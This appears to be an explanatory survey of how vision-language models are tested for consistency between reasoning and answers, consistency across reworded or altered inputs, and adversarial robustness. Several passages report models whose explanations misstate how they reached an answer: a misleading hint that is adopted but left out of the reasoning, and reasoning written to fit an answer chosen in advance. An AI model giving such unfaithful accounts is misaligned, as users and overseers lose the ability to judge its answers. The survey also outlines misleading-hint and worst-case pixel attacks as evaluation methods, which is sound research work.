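# Explanation consistency and adversarial robustness of large vision-language models

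## What is being tested: answers, explanations and changes to the input

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. A VLM can answer a question about a photograph, and most current VLMs can also give an explanation for their answer. Developers have begun to build VLMs into driving systems, diagnostic support and document processing (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, *VLM-RobustBench*, 2026). In these uses, someone may act on the answer and may rely on the explanation to decide whether to do so.

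Explanation consistency is the degree to which an explanation agrees with the answer, the model's other explanations and the image. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which answers stay correct when someone alters the input to cause an error. The two are related in practice because users often have only the explanation to help them notice a wrong answer.

### From a picture to an answer

In most VLMs, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection layer converts those vectors into a format that a language model can process, and the language model generates the response. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model with this design. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA with making this design the standard that the InternVL and Qwen-VL model families later adopted.

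Take a photograph of a skier in goggles, with the question "Is the skier wearing goggles?", and run both through LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the original model. The photograph enters at 336×336 pixels. The vision encoder is the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It cuts the photograph into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces a vector for each, which gives the 576 visual tokens per image that *Script* (2025) reports. In the original LLaVA the projection layer is a single matrix:

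Hᵥ = W · Zᵥ, with Zᵥ = g(Xᵥ)

Here Xᵥ is the image, g the vision encoder, Zᵥ the encoder's output and W the matrix. The result Hᵥ is a row of visual tokens, vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for pieces of words. LLaVA-1.5 puts a small neural network in place of W. The visual tokens V then join the question's tokens Q in one sequence, and the language model writes its response one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026) gives the probability of a whole response as a product, which written out is:

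p(response) = p(y₁ | V, Q) × p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) × p(y₃ | V, Q, y₁, y₂) × …

Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. For the skier, y₁ might be "Yes".

Two features of LLaVA's training matter for testing it. First, Liu and colleagues never changed the vision encoder. They trained W alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and responses. LLaVA's first stage is therefore an exact copy of a public CLIP model that anyone can download. Second, a text-only version of GPT-4 generated the 158,000 examples from captions and lists of labelled boxes. In 77,000 of them, the response was an exercise in step-by-step reasoning, so LLaVA learned to write reasoning about pictures from text that GPT-4 had produced without access to the images.

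The encoder also limits the visual information available to the language model. According to *From Pixels to Words*, CLIP-style encoders keep the general meaning of a scene but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial detail. The language model may therefore receive no information about a goggle strap a few pixels wide, but it can still write a sentence about the strap.

Newer models refine the same three parts. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) describes a model with a further-trained SigLIP-2 encoder and a projection layer that merges each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token. Features from three depths of the encoder also go straight into the first three layers of the language model. A minority of models have no separate encoder and learn directly from raw image patches. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues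 (2026) predict that such models will match the usual design at around 10²² training operations, far fewer than today's flagship models use, but will need considerably more for tasks such as captioning and reading text in images.

### Kinds of explanation

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that it writes afterwards. In the product formula above, the answer is conditioned on the chain-of-thought tokens, so they can influence it, although nothing guarantees that they do. The model writes a post-hoc explanation once the answer is fixed, so the explanation cannot change that answer.

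*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced the VQA-X dataset, which made post-hoc explanation a standard task. The dataset contains about 42,000 explanations written by human annotators for some 33,000 question-answer pairs. The paper's model, trained on this dataset, predicts an answer, then generates a justification from the image, the question and that answer. In one example, the answer to "Can these people arrest someone?" is yes, "Because they are Vancouver police", as a banner on their motorcycles shows.

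*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, shows the method's weakness with a photograph of a person skiing. Asked what the person was doing, the model correctly answered "Skiing". It weighted the skis and legs most while answering, but while justifying the answer it gave most weight to other image regions, which its written explanation then discussed. The paper therefore distinguishes introspective explanations, which reflect how the network reached its decision, from justifications, which give evidence that a person would accept.

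A heatmap assigns every region of the image a score for how much that region mattered. Some heatmaps display attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly each visual token feeds into later computation. Others come from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, or from hiding parts of the image and measuring how the output changes. A heatmap can be checked very directly by erasing the regions it marks and asking the question again. Text can also be checked, since a reader told about a strap can look for it. *AnswerMap* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that heatmaps are preferable because a sentence names no region and so nothing in it can be tested against the image.

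*AnswerMap* reports this check for Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about text in images. The paper proposes a method that scores regions by showing the model strips of the image one at a time. Greying out the eighth of the image that this method scored highest changed 53% of previously correct answers. The figure was 19% with the best attention map and 8% with a random region. Most answers therefore stayed the same without the regions the attention map marked, even though such maps look like explanations.

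### What an explanation can get right or wrong

Reasoning-answer consistency means that the conclusion in the explanation matches the answer. Cross-input consistency means that answers and explanations keep their meaning when the input changes in form but not in meaning. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) uses essentially this definition for responses in general. An evaluator can measure both kinds of consistency by comparing outputs with one another, without looking inside the model.

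Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and call for faithfulness to be measured by degree rather than judged as present or absent.

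The literature uses "faithfulness" loosely. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, use it for whether the chain of thought matches the final answer, but acknowledge that the interpretability literature means something stronger. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, object to "faithfulness" tests that edit the input and compare the outputs. Such tests have given scores from 0% to 100% on the same models and data. Parcalabescu and Frank call them self-consistency tests because they don't examine the model's inner workings. The sections below use "faithfulness" only in the stronger sense.

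Robustness is whether a model's answers stay correct when the input changes. The usual measure under attack is robust accuracy, the share of all test items that the model still answers correctly.

The skier example shows that an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the model writes, "Yes. A tinted lens covers the eyes and a strap runs around the helmet," and this description fits the photograph. If the same model also answers yes for a bare-faced skier, because captions in its training data mention goggles wherever they mention skiing, then its explanation is plausible and agrees with the answer but is unfaithful. "Yes, because skiers usually wear goggles" would be faithful, but a user who wanted evidence from the picture would find it poor.

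Other combinations are just as easy to construct. A model might reason that the skier's eyes are bare and then answer "yes", and do so for every rewording of the question. It would then have perfect cross-input consistency but no reasoning-answer consistency. (Zhao and colleagues show a real response that chooses the correct option after reasoning that asserts the opposite.) If the prompt falsely states that the skier forgot the goggles, a model may write "The eyes are uncovered, so no" and answer "no". The reasoning and answer agree, but both are wrong, and the response doesn't mention the false remark that caused the error. An answer can also be robust while its explanation is unstable, as when a model answers "yes" for every alteration of the image but cites the strap one time, the glare on the lens the next and the helmet after that.

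### Why consistency is not robustness

Chou and colleagues argue that cross-input consistency and robustness do not guarantee each other. A model that returns the same phrase for every input is perfectly consistent but neither accurate nor robust. Consistency does not depend on whether the answers are correct, whereas an attacker can only make an answer wrong if it was right to begin with.

A model can give inconsistent answers without any attack having succeeded, because many questions have several correct answers. Asked what a skier is wearing, a model might answer "goggles" to one phrasing of the question and "a red jacket" to another. The answers differ in meaning, but both are correct, so an attack that aims to turn right answers into wrong ones has failed. Chou and colleagues add that their tests assume a cooperative user and report average behaviour, while work on adversarial robustness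 assumes an opponent and examines the worst case.

The second half of this argument depends on the questions being open-ended. "Is the skier wearing goggles?" has one correct answer, so a model that answers correctly under every rewording is also consistent. The conclusion still holds for such questions because the two kinds of test change different things. An answer that stays the same when pixels are altered may still change when the user rephrases the question. The paper's abstract calls consistency a necessary condition for robustness, which makes sense only if "robustness" there means general reliability rather than adversarial robustness.

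### Four ways to change the input

Rewording a question is meant to keep its meaning, so "Does the skier have goggles on?" should get the same answer as the original question. Restyling a photograph, for instance into greyscale, is the visual equivalent. When Chou and colleagues had people check 300 machine-written rewordings and 300 restyled images, 93% of the rewordings and 86% of the images kept their meaning, so some apparent inconsistency comes from flaws in the test.

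Ordinary image damage comes from cameras, weather and software, not from someone trying to cause an error. Saxena and colleagues catalogue 49 kinds, including noise, blur, fog, compression, rotation and watermarks. They apply 42 at three strengths and the other seven as on-off changes, which makes 133 settings. How bad the damage looks is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. Across nine models, a faint blur resembling frosted glass lowered accuracy on a general perception benchmark by 8.1 percentage points, while heavy darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Some damage also changes the right answer. For example, mirroring a photograph of a skier changes the answer to which way the skier is facing, but not to whether the photograph shows goggles.

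Misleading hints push the model towards a wrong answer but leave the evidence in place. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) endorse a wrong option with either a written suggestion or marks on the image, while keeping the question, the options and the correct answer fixed. Without a hint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called a polygon in one scene purple. With either hint, it answered red and did not mention the hint in its reasoning. A case like this, in which the model adopts a misleading hint but leaves it out of its explanation, is a silent failure. Zhao and colleagues use false captions, and they also begin the model's chain of thought with a wrong statement and let the model continue. Few users would begin the reasoning this way, but doing so shows how closely the answer follows the written reasoning.

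Worst-case pixel changes come from an attacker who searches, by calculation or repeated trial, for the alteration that does the most harm. With no limit the attacker could simply paint the goggles out, so researchers impose a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A digital photograph normally stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. Software often rescales these values to run from 0 to 1, which is why papers write ε as a fraction. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 of the 255 steps in each colour channel, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In symbols, for an original image x and an altered image x′:

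|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter all 338,688 values in a 336×336 photograph. Brightening the whole picture by 8 steps would reach the limit, and few people would notice. In an attack of the same size, the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each value. Ordinary damage often far exceeds the limit, since a blur can shift values along a sharp edge by a hundred steps. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore doesn't show how well a model handles blur, and it can be compared only with other results at the same ε.

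The table matches what an evaluator may want to know to a test that answers it.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation lead to the answer given? | Compare the explanation's conclusion with the final answer |
| Do responses keep their meaning across equivalent inputs? | Reword the question or restyle the image, then compare meanings |
| Does the answer depend on the evidence cited? | Erase the cited region and ask again; erase a random region of equal size as a control |
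| Do misleading hints steer the model silently? | Add a hint; record the answer and whether the explanation mentions the hint |
| Do the answer and the explanation draw on the same inputs? | Compute each input's contribution to both (for example with Shapley values) and compare |
| Does everyday image damage cause errors? | Subtract accuracy on damaged images from accuracy on clean ones |
| Can an attacker cause errors? | Search for the most harmful change within ε; report robust accuracy |
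| Do people find the explanation convincing? | Ask human raters, and treat the result as plausibility only |

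## Does the reasoning support the answer given?

A model can conclude one thing in its reasoning and then give a different answer. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera in a photograph. The model reasoned that the cone looked smaller and so must be farther away, and concluded that "the trailer is closer to the camera". It then answered "traffic cone", which was correct. The response counts as correct when accuracy is scored, but a user who read the reasoning would have grounds to distrust the answer.

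### Comparing two conclusions

The evaluator first needs to separate the reasoning from the answer, usually by instructing the model to put each between its own pair of tags. Some commercial models don't return their full reasoning. In tests on text-only tasks, *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 returned no reasoning under its default settings and that Gemini 3.1 Pro returned only a summary. If a summary disagrees with the answer, the error may be in the summary rather than in the reasoning.

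The next step is to extract what each part concludes. Cao and colleagues use GPT-5 as the judge, prompting it for the option the reasoning commits to, the option in the answer tags, and a verdict on whether the two match. For benchmark responses, they leave the correct answer out of the prompt and tell the judge not to guess it, since a judge given the answer might read it into vague reasoning. An option's letter and its text count as the same answer, but "orange" and "light orange" do not. Zhao and colleagues tell their judge to use the last conclusion before the answer, so a model can revise its conclusion along the way without penalty.

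When answers take a fixed form, a program can replace the judge. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) used the same rule-based extractor on the reasoning and the answer. After they planted a false statement in a model's reasoning, they found mismatches between the two in up to 12.0% of its responses.

The inconsistency rate is then:

IR = inconsistent responses / valid responses

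### Responses with no conclusion to compare

Cao and colleagues define a valid response as one from which the judge can extract both the reasoning and the answer. Their judge labels each response Yes (consistent), No (inconsistent) or None (the reasoning or the answer has no extractable conclusion). By this definition, None responses should be excluded from the rate, but the paper's labelling rules treat them as inconsistent.

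The paper also sorts all responses by correctness and consistency, so readers can check which rule produced the reported numbers. For the baseline Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, a benchmark of maths problems with figures, the two inconsistent groups make up 1.48% and 59.24% of responses, or 60.7% together, but the reported IR is 15.8%. On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, the corresponding values are close, at 16.5% and 16.3%.

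The most likely explanation is that the reported IR leaves out None responses, while the breakdown counts them as inconsistent. In that case, about 53% of the MathVision responses had no extractable conclusion and only about 7% contradicted themselves. This reconstruction is not exact, because the breakdown implies an accuracy of 10.6% and the paper reports 13.0%.

The choice of rule also changes what the paper's training method appears to achieve. On MathVision, the reported IR falls from 15.8% to 8.3%, while the inconsistent share in the breakdown falls from 60.7% to 30.8%. By the same reconstruction, outright contradictions barely fall, from about 7% to 6% of all responses, while None responses fall from about 53% to 25%. The training would then mainly make the model state a conclusion more often, which is useful but not what most readers would take a lower "inconsistency rate" to mean.

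A missing conclusion can have several causes. One MathVision question asks which of five buildings cannot be made by moving a single cube. The baseline model concluded that none of them could be made this way, which doesn't support choosing any one option, but it answered A. Other responses hit the length limit before giving a final answer, as 16.6% of the reasoning runs on one task did in *From Perception to Integration* (2026).

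Evaluators handle these cases in incompatible ways.

| Rule | No usable reasoning | No final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, formula | Left out | Left out |
| Cao and colleagues, labelling rule | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Zhao and colleagues | Consistent, if there is no reasoning at all | Inconsistent |
| Santano | Inconsistent | Left out |

Zhao and colleagues' rule counts a model as perfectly consistent if it answers every question without any reasoning. The simplest fix is to exclude None responses from the IR and report their share next to it, so that readers can also calculate the rate with them included.

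### Why accuracy and inconsistency are not enough

In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions, and a conclusion can be extracted from both the reasoning and the final answer in every response. The reasoning contradicts 24 of the 160 correct answers and 6 of the 40 wrong ones.

| | Agrees with reasoning | Contradicts reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 136 (68%) | 24 (12%) | 160 (80%) |
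| Wrong answer | 34 (17%) | 6 (3%) | 40 (20%) |
| Total | 170 (85%) | 30 (15%) | 200 (100%) |

Accuracy is 80% and inconsistency is 15%, but these two figures alone don't determine how many responses are both correct and consistent. The share could range from 65%, if all 30 contradictions fell on correct answers, to 80%, if they all fell on wrong ones. The actual share is 68%, which can be calculated only from the four inner cells.

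Anyone who reads both the reasoning and the answer can see when they contradict each other, but readers get no such warning when a wrong answer comes with matching reasoning. A model with a lower inconsistency rate can therefore be worse. Cao and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with different rewards for consistency, on CVBench, a test of counting and spatial judgement. The version with the lower rate (5.95% against 7.36%) was less accurate (75.3% against 78.2%) and gave more wrong answers with matching reasoning (22.1% of responses against 19.0%).

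When a wrong answer contradicts its reasoning, the four cells don't show whether the reasoning reached the right answer. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report results for Video-R1-7B on MMVU, a benchmark of specialist questions about videos. Correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses, and wrong reasoning by a correct answer in 2.5%. Cao and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their own models, whose final answers were right more often than the conclusions they contradicted. To know which part to trust, an evaluator also has to score the reasoning's conclusion.

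### Auditing the judge

All these figures depend on the judge's labels. Zhao and colleagues had three language models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) label the same responses. On the five main benchmarks, all three gave the same label to 89.2% to 94.2% of responses.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because judges that label most responses "consistent" will often coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

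κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which works for three or more judges, uses the average agreement between pairs. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, all three judges agreed on 89.2% of responses. In the other 10.8%, one pair out of three agreed, so Pₒ = 0.892 + 0.108/3 = 0.928. If the judges label three-quarters of responses consistent, then Pₑ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and κ = 0.303/0.375 = 0.81, which matches the published value. Across the five benchmarks, κ ranges from 0.81 to 0.88.

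Such scores show that the judges apply the instructions in much the same way, but they could all be making the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested models that grade essays, dialogues and other texts. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the most confident errors of one judge, a classifier called Jev, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about half expected if errors were independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Comparing two conclusions is less subjective than grading an essay, so judges probably do better at it, but checking this requires human labels.

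Zhao and colleagues collected such labels for 600 responses, with three annotators for each. The annotators were unanimous on 92.3% of the responses, and their majority label matched Qwen3-32B's on 91.8% (κ = 0.81). Qwen3-32B flagged 167 of the 175 responses that the annotators labeled inconsistent, but it also flagged 41 of the 425 they labeled consistent. About one in five of its flags was a false alarm, and it labeled 34.7% of all responses inconsistent, compared with 29.2% for the annotators.

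False alarms do more damage when real contradictions are rare. At this judge's error rate, a model that never contradicted itself would still receive an IR of 9.6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which for inconsistency becomes:

corrected rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the share of truly inconsistent responses that the judge flags, and f is the share of consistent ones that it wrongly flags. In the human study, c = 167/175 = 0.954 and f = 41/425 = 0.0965. If a judge with these rates had produced the 15% in the invented example, the corrected rate would be (0.15 − 0.0965)/(0.954 − 0.0965), or 6.2%. With only 200 responses, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 0% to 13%.

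The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for the new responses. Two-thirds of the 600 responses came from prompts with planted misleading reasoning, so the rates may differ for ordinary questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates fits every model in a comparison. Someone comparing two models should therefore have people label responses from both. The number of labels needed is manageable. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points when test data are plentiful.

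Results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Santano built a test set of 60 text-only transcripts, many of them edited to contain a known inconsistency. Overall recall, a measure of how many cases the judge identified correctly, ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 across three judge models given the same prompt. Even the best judge recognised none of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself before reaching an answer.

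### Shuffling the options

Huang and colleagues, who developed the ACRE training method, use two rates. The first, the CoT and Answer Consistency Rate (CACR), is the share of all test items on which a judge finds that the reasoning and the answer agree, so any response that the judge cannot call consistent lowers the score, whatever the reason. Human experts also labelled 50 responses per benchmark. For one model on MMVU, they put the rate at 82%, while the judge, GPT-4o-mini, put it at 79.7%. The margin of error for 50 responses is about 11 percentage points, so this check supports the judge's approximate rate but is too imprecise to confirm the differences of two or three points between models.

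For the second rate, the Option Shuffling Consistency Rate (OSCR), the model first reasons and answers as usual. The evaluator then shuffles the answer options, keeps the video and the reasoning fixed, and asks for a new answer. OSCR is the share of items on which the model chooses the same option both times.

CACR and OSCR can move in opposite directions. On MMVU, a model trained on written examples of reasoning had a CACR of 82.3% and an OSCR of 31.4%. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards sampled responses whose final answers are verified as correct, CACR fell to 79.7% and OSCR rose to 49.8%.

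Huang and colleagues attribute the low OSCR to reasoning that ends with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C stands for a different option, so a model that answers C again fails the test even though it has followed its reasoning literally. On VideoMME, a set of four-option questions about videos, the model trained on written examples had an OSCR of 12.5%, half the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model is following the old letter, since random instability would not push the rate below chance. A low OSCR can therefore reflect either dependence on letters or reasoning that fails to settle the answer. Replacing each letter in the reasoning with the option's text before shuffling would help separate the two.

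### Reasoning written to fit the answer

A model that picks an answer first and then writes reasoning to fit it can pass both of these tests. For example, the model that answers "yes" to goggles for every skier describes a strap and lens, which support "yes", so the judge would be right to call the response consistent. Shuffling the options would change nothing either, because the reasoning refers to the goggles and not to a letter. Santano acknowledges that in text-only tasks, too, a transcript that passes may contain entirely post-hoc reasoning.

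Testing whether the reasoning contributed to the answer requires intervening or looking inside the model. *From Perception to Integration* does both. It cuts the reasoning short at several points and asks for an answer, and it also tries to read the answer from the model's internal state. Before the reasoning began, neither method was consistently accurate across the four models tested. By the last reasoning token, both were highly accurate for all four, so the reasoning probably helped produce the answer on that task.

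## Do explanations agree across equivalent questions and images?

A model whose reasoning always matches its answer can still change that answer when the question is reworded. Testing for this requires a set of inputs that should all get the same answer and a rule for deciding whether two responses mean the same thing. Most published tests apply the rule only to answers. Explanations are harder to compare because two different explanations of the same answer can both be right.

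### Building sets of equivalent inputs

Questions are easy to reword with a language model, and the rewordings imitate how different people would ask the same thing. One radiologist may ask whether there is evidence of a collapsed lung and another whether the scan shows one. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM, on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and measured a 14.6% rate of reversed answers when the questions were reworded.

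A reworded question is not equivalent to the original if it invites a different kind of reply. In MM-R3, a benchmark by Chou and colleagues, one example asks in three ways what some vessels in a photograph are made of. Several models replied "yes" to the version beginning "Can you identify the material". The benchmark counts this as inconsistent with "copper", although "yes" is a literal answer to the question. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight wordings of a question about an object's colour. InternVL-26B's success rate was between 55% and 57% for the versions beginning "Can you tell me" and "Describe", and above 76% for the others.

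A program can generate every order of a multiple-choice question's options without a language model (six orders for three options, 24 for four). Reordering doesn't change the question's meaning unless an option refers to the others, as "all of the above" does. As with ACRE's option-shuffling rate, the evaluator has to compare the text of the chosen options instead of their letters, because the same letter can label a different option after reordering.

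Images are harder to change without affecting the right answer. Restyling can erase what the question is about. When Chou and colleagues shrank images to 224×224 pixels before restyling them, LLaVA-1.5's consistency was 31%, compared with 61% at 1024×1024. Small shifts are safer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the cut-off strip round to the other side. GPT-4o changed its answer for 8% of the shifted images, but 19% of the original images had at least one shift that changed the answer. The second figure grows with the number of variants tested per image, so it is hard to interpret without that number. Rosenfeld and colleagues also rotated images by 30 degrees, which can change the right answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Mirroring can also change the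 right answer to some questions.

Masking an object in different ways tests whether a model infers the same thing from the surroundings each time. However, masks of different shapes hide different amounts of the image, and some models describe the mask instead of the hidden object. When Chou and colleagues covered a bench in three ways, Qwen-VL-Chat called the hidden object "a bench", "a yellow object" and "a green wooden slat sign".

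Logically equivalent questions are a stronger test than rewordings, because a model cannot pass by recognising similar phrases. They are also the easiest to write incorrectly. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs "Has the batter hit the ball?" with "Is the ball flying towards or away from the batter?" If the batter swings and misses, the ball flies past, so "no" and "away" are both correct. Another pair asks whether there are more people than cars, and then whether the number of people is "greater or less". If the numbers are equal, the answer to the first question is "no", but neither option in the second is correct.

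Some tests require the answer to change. *Lost in Space?* (2026) swapped two photographs taken from different viewpoints, which reverses the direction in which the camera moved. GPT-5 reversed its answer in only 59.7% of 300 cases, where guessing would give 50%. A model that gives the same answer to everything would fail this kind of test but do well on every other test described here.

Repeated sampling puts the same input to the model several times. Equivalence is then certain, but the result depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the likeliest token, and all the samples normally agree. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses this to isolate the effect of wording. It collects one such response to each of k rewordings and calculates:

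agreement = (responses that give the most common answer) / k

If four of five rewordings produce "yes", agreement is 0.8, and chance in the sampling cannot explain the fifth response.

### MM-R3

MM-R3 (2024) combines three of these methods. For question rephrasing, Chou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three versions of each question longer than ten words, and gave it the correct answer so that the new versions would have the same answer. This produced 3,516 questions about 760 images. For image restyling, they rendered 1,332 photographs of landmarks and indoor scenes in four styles and asked for a two-sentence description of the place. For context reasoning, they hid an object in each of 1,500 photographs behind lines, shapes or patches of colour, and asked what the object was.

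Chou and colleagues measure correctness by accuracy, which is the share of responses that contain the reference answer word for word, and by the average similarity of responses to the reference answer. For consistency, they use a model called Sentence-BERT to turn each response into a vector, and count two responses as consistent if the similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.7. They also report the average similarity between responses. To get an overall score, they average the two correctness measures, average the two consistency measures, and take the harmonic mean of the results. For GPT-4o on rephrased questions, correctness averages 58.0 and consistency averages 66.4, so the overall score is 61.9.

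The table shows accuracy followed by consistency, in per cent.

| Model | Rephrased questions | Restyled images | Masked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 25 / 48 | 13 / 38 | 28 / 82 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 30 / 37 | 9 / 26 | 24 / 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31 / 48 | 10 / 50 | 29 / 68 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 29 / 45 | 13 / 70 | 25 / 39 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36 / 55 | 8 / 23 | 20 / 31 |
| BLIP-3 | 31 / 48 | 12 / 51 | 28 / 40 |
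| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 / 58 | 14 / 53 | 55 / 45 |
| GPT-4V | 50 / 55 | 10 / 53 | 33 / 34 |
| GPT-4o | 47 / 61 | 16 / 80 | 52 / 49 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are not necessarily more consistent. The results for masked objects support this best. Gemini was twice as accurate as BLIP-2 on them but far less consistent, and across the nine models, the published accuracy and consistency scores correlate at only about 0.1. For rephrased questions, the correlation is about 0.7. The accuracy figures for restyled images are weak evidence either way, since a model can describe a church well without using the reference label.

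To see how much of the variation was chance, Chou and colleagues also gave the models each unaltered input four times. GPT-4o's responses agreed 85% of the time when a question was repeated and 61% when it was reworded, so wording accounts for roughly 25 points of disagreement. For LLaVA-1.5, run at temperature zero, agreement fell from 100% to 48%. People's answers on a sample of 100 masked objects were much more consistent, at 95%, although only 66% matched the reference word.

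To improve consistency, Chou and colleagues propose an adapter, a small network that reads the encoded image and question and adds a short prefix to the language model's input. They trained only the adapter, on about 74,000 separate examples of the same three tasks. Consistency on rephrased questions rose by about ten points for both BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. On OKVQA, an existing benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 57.1%. Accuracy and consistency both rose substantially on the two image tasks, which Chou and colleagues attribute largely to the original models never having trained on such images. Those gains may therefore come more from practice at the tasks than from a general resistance to changes of form.

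### Option order, logic and data formats

Quan, Guinaudeau and Satoh (2025), in *Évaluation de la cohérence des modèles vision-langage*, tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and the much smaller MM-CoT on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many without images. They used every order of the answer options and five rewordings. Both models were trained on ScienceQA, and both are older than this French version of the paper, which the EvalLLM workshop published in 2026. LLaVA chose the same option as in the original order 89.1% of the time and MM-CoT 94.1%, although their accuracy was almost equal (91.5% and 91.0%). Under rewording, the rates were 87.5% and 91.8%.

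When a model's answer to a question changed with the order of the options, accuracy was still 51% for LLaVA and 46% for MM-CoT. Quan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes reach the right answer by chance. However, much of this result follows from arithmetic. A two-option question has two orders, and if the model picks a different option in each, exactly one pick is right, so accuracy on such questions must be 50% whatever caused the inconsistency.

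ConVBench, a benchmark by Jing and colleagues, has 686 images, each with two linked questions. A VLM wrote most of the question pairs, and people checked them all. The VLM was instructed to make the second question hard to answer from the first answer without the image, so many pairs are equivalent only given what the image shows. Jing and colleagues count a pair as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong. They call the share of pairs with both answers right "robust accuracy", but "both-correct rate" is clearer here because no attack is involved.

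Among the existing models, GPT-4.1 had the highest consistency (76.8%), with a both-correct rate of 71.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a consistency of 53.3% and a both-correct rate of 32.8%, little better than the 50% and 25% expected from guessing between two options. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny reached 62.1% consistency but had a both-correct rate of only 4.4%, so it got both questions wrong on nearly 58% of images. These figures imply that it answered only about 23% of individual questions correctly, which is worse than guessing and suggests that many of its responses were not usable answers. The metric counts two unusable responses as agreement.

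High accuracy alone also produces agreement. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 answered about 83% of individual questions correctly. If its errors on the two questions were unrelated, it would get both right about 68% of the time, close to the 71% observed. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) builds this comparison into its test, which presents measurements of how materials transmit or absorb light as four kinds of table and two kinds of plot. A simple program answered every table question correctly, so the tables contained the necessary information.

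OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, set to reason briefly before answering, gave the same answer in all six formats for 78% of questions about one set of materials, and all those answers were correct. If its errors in different formats had been unrelated, the expected rate would have been 73%. A smaller model, d3-nano, did so for 37% of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong.

Some errors also arose when a question asked about wavelength but the table listed energies. Light with a longer wavelength has lower energy, so these questions take an extra step. On such questions about gold nanoparticles, the text-only classifier Jev got just 28% of two-option comparisons right, well below chance. It was probably getting the direction backwards, because asking about energy instead raised its accuracy by 48 points. The same rewording lowered d3-nano's accuracy on those tables by 25 points.

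### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

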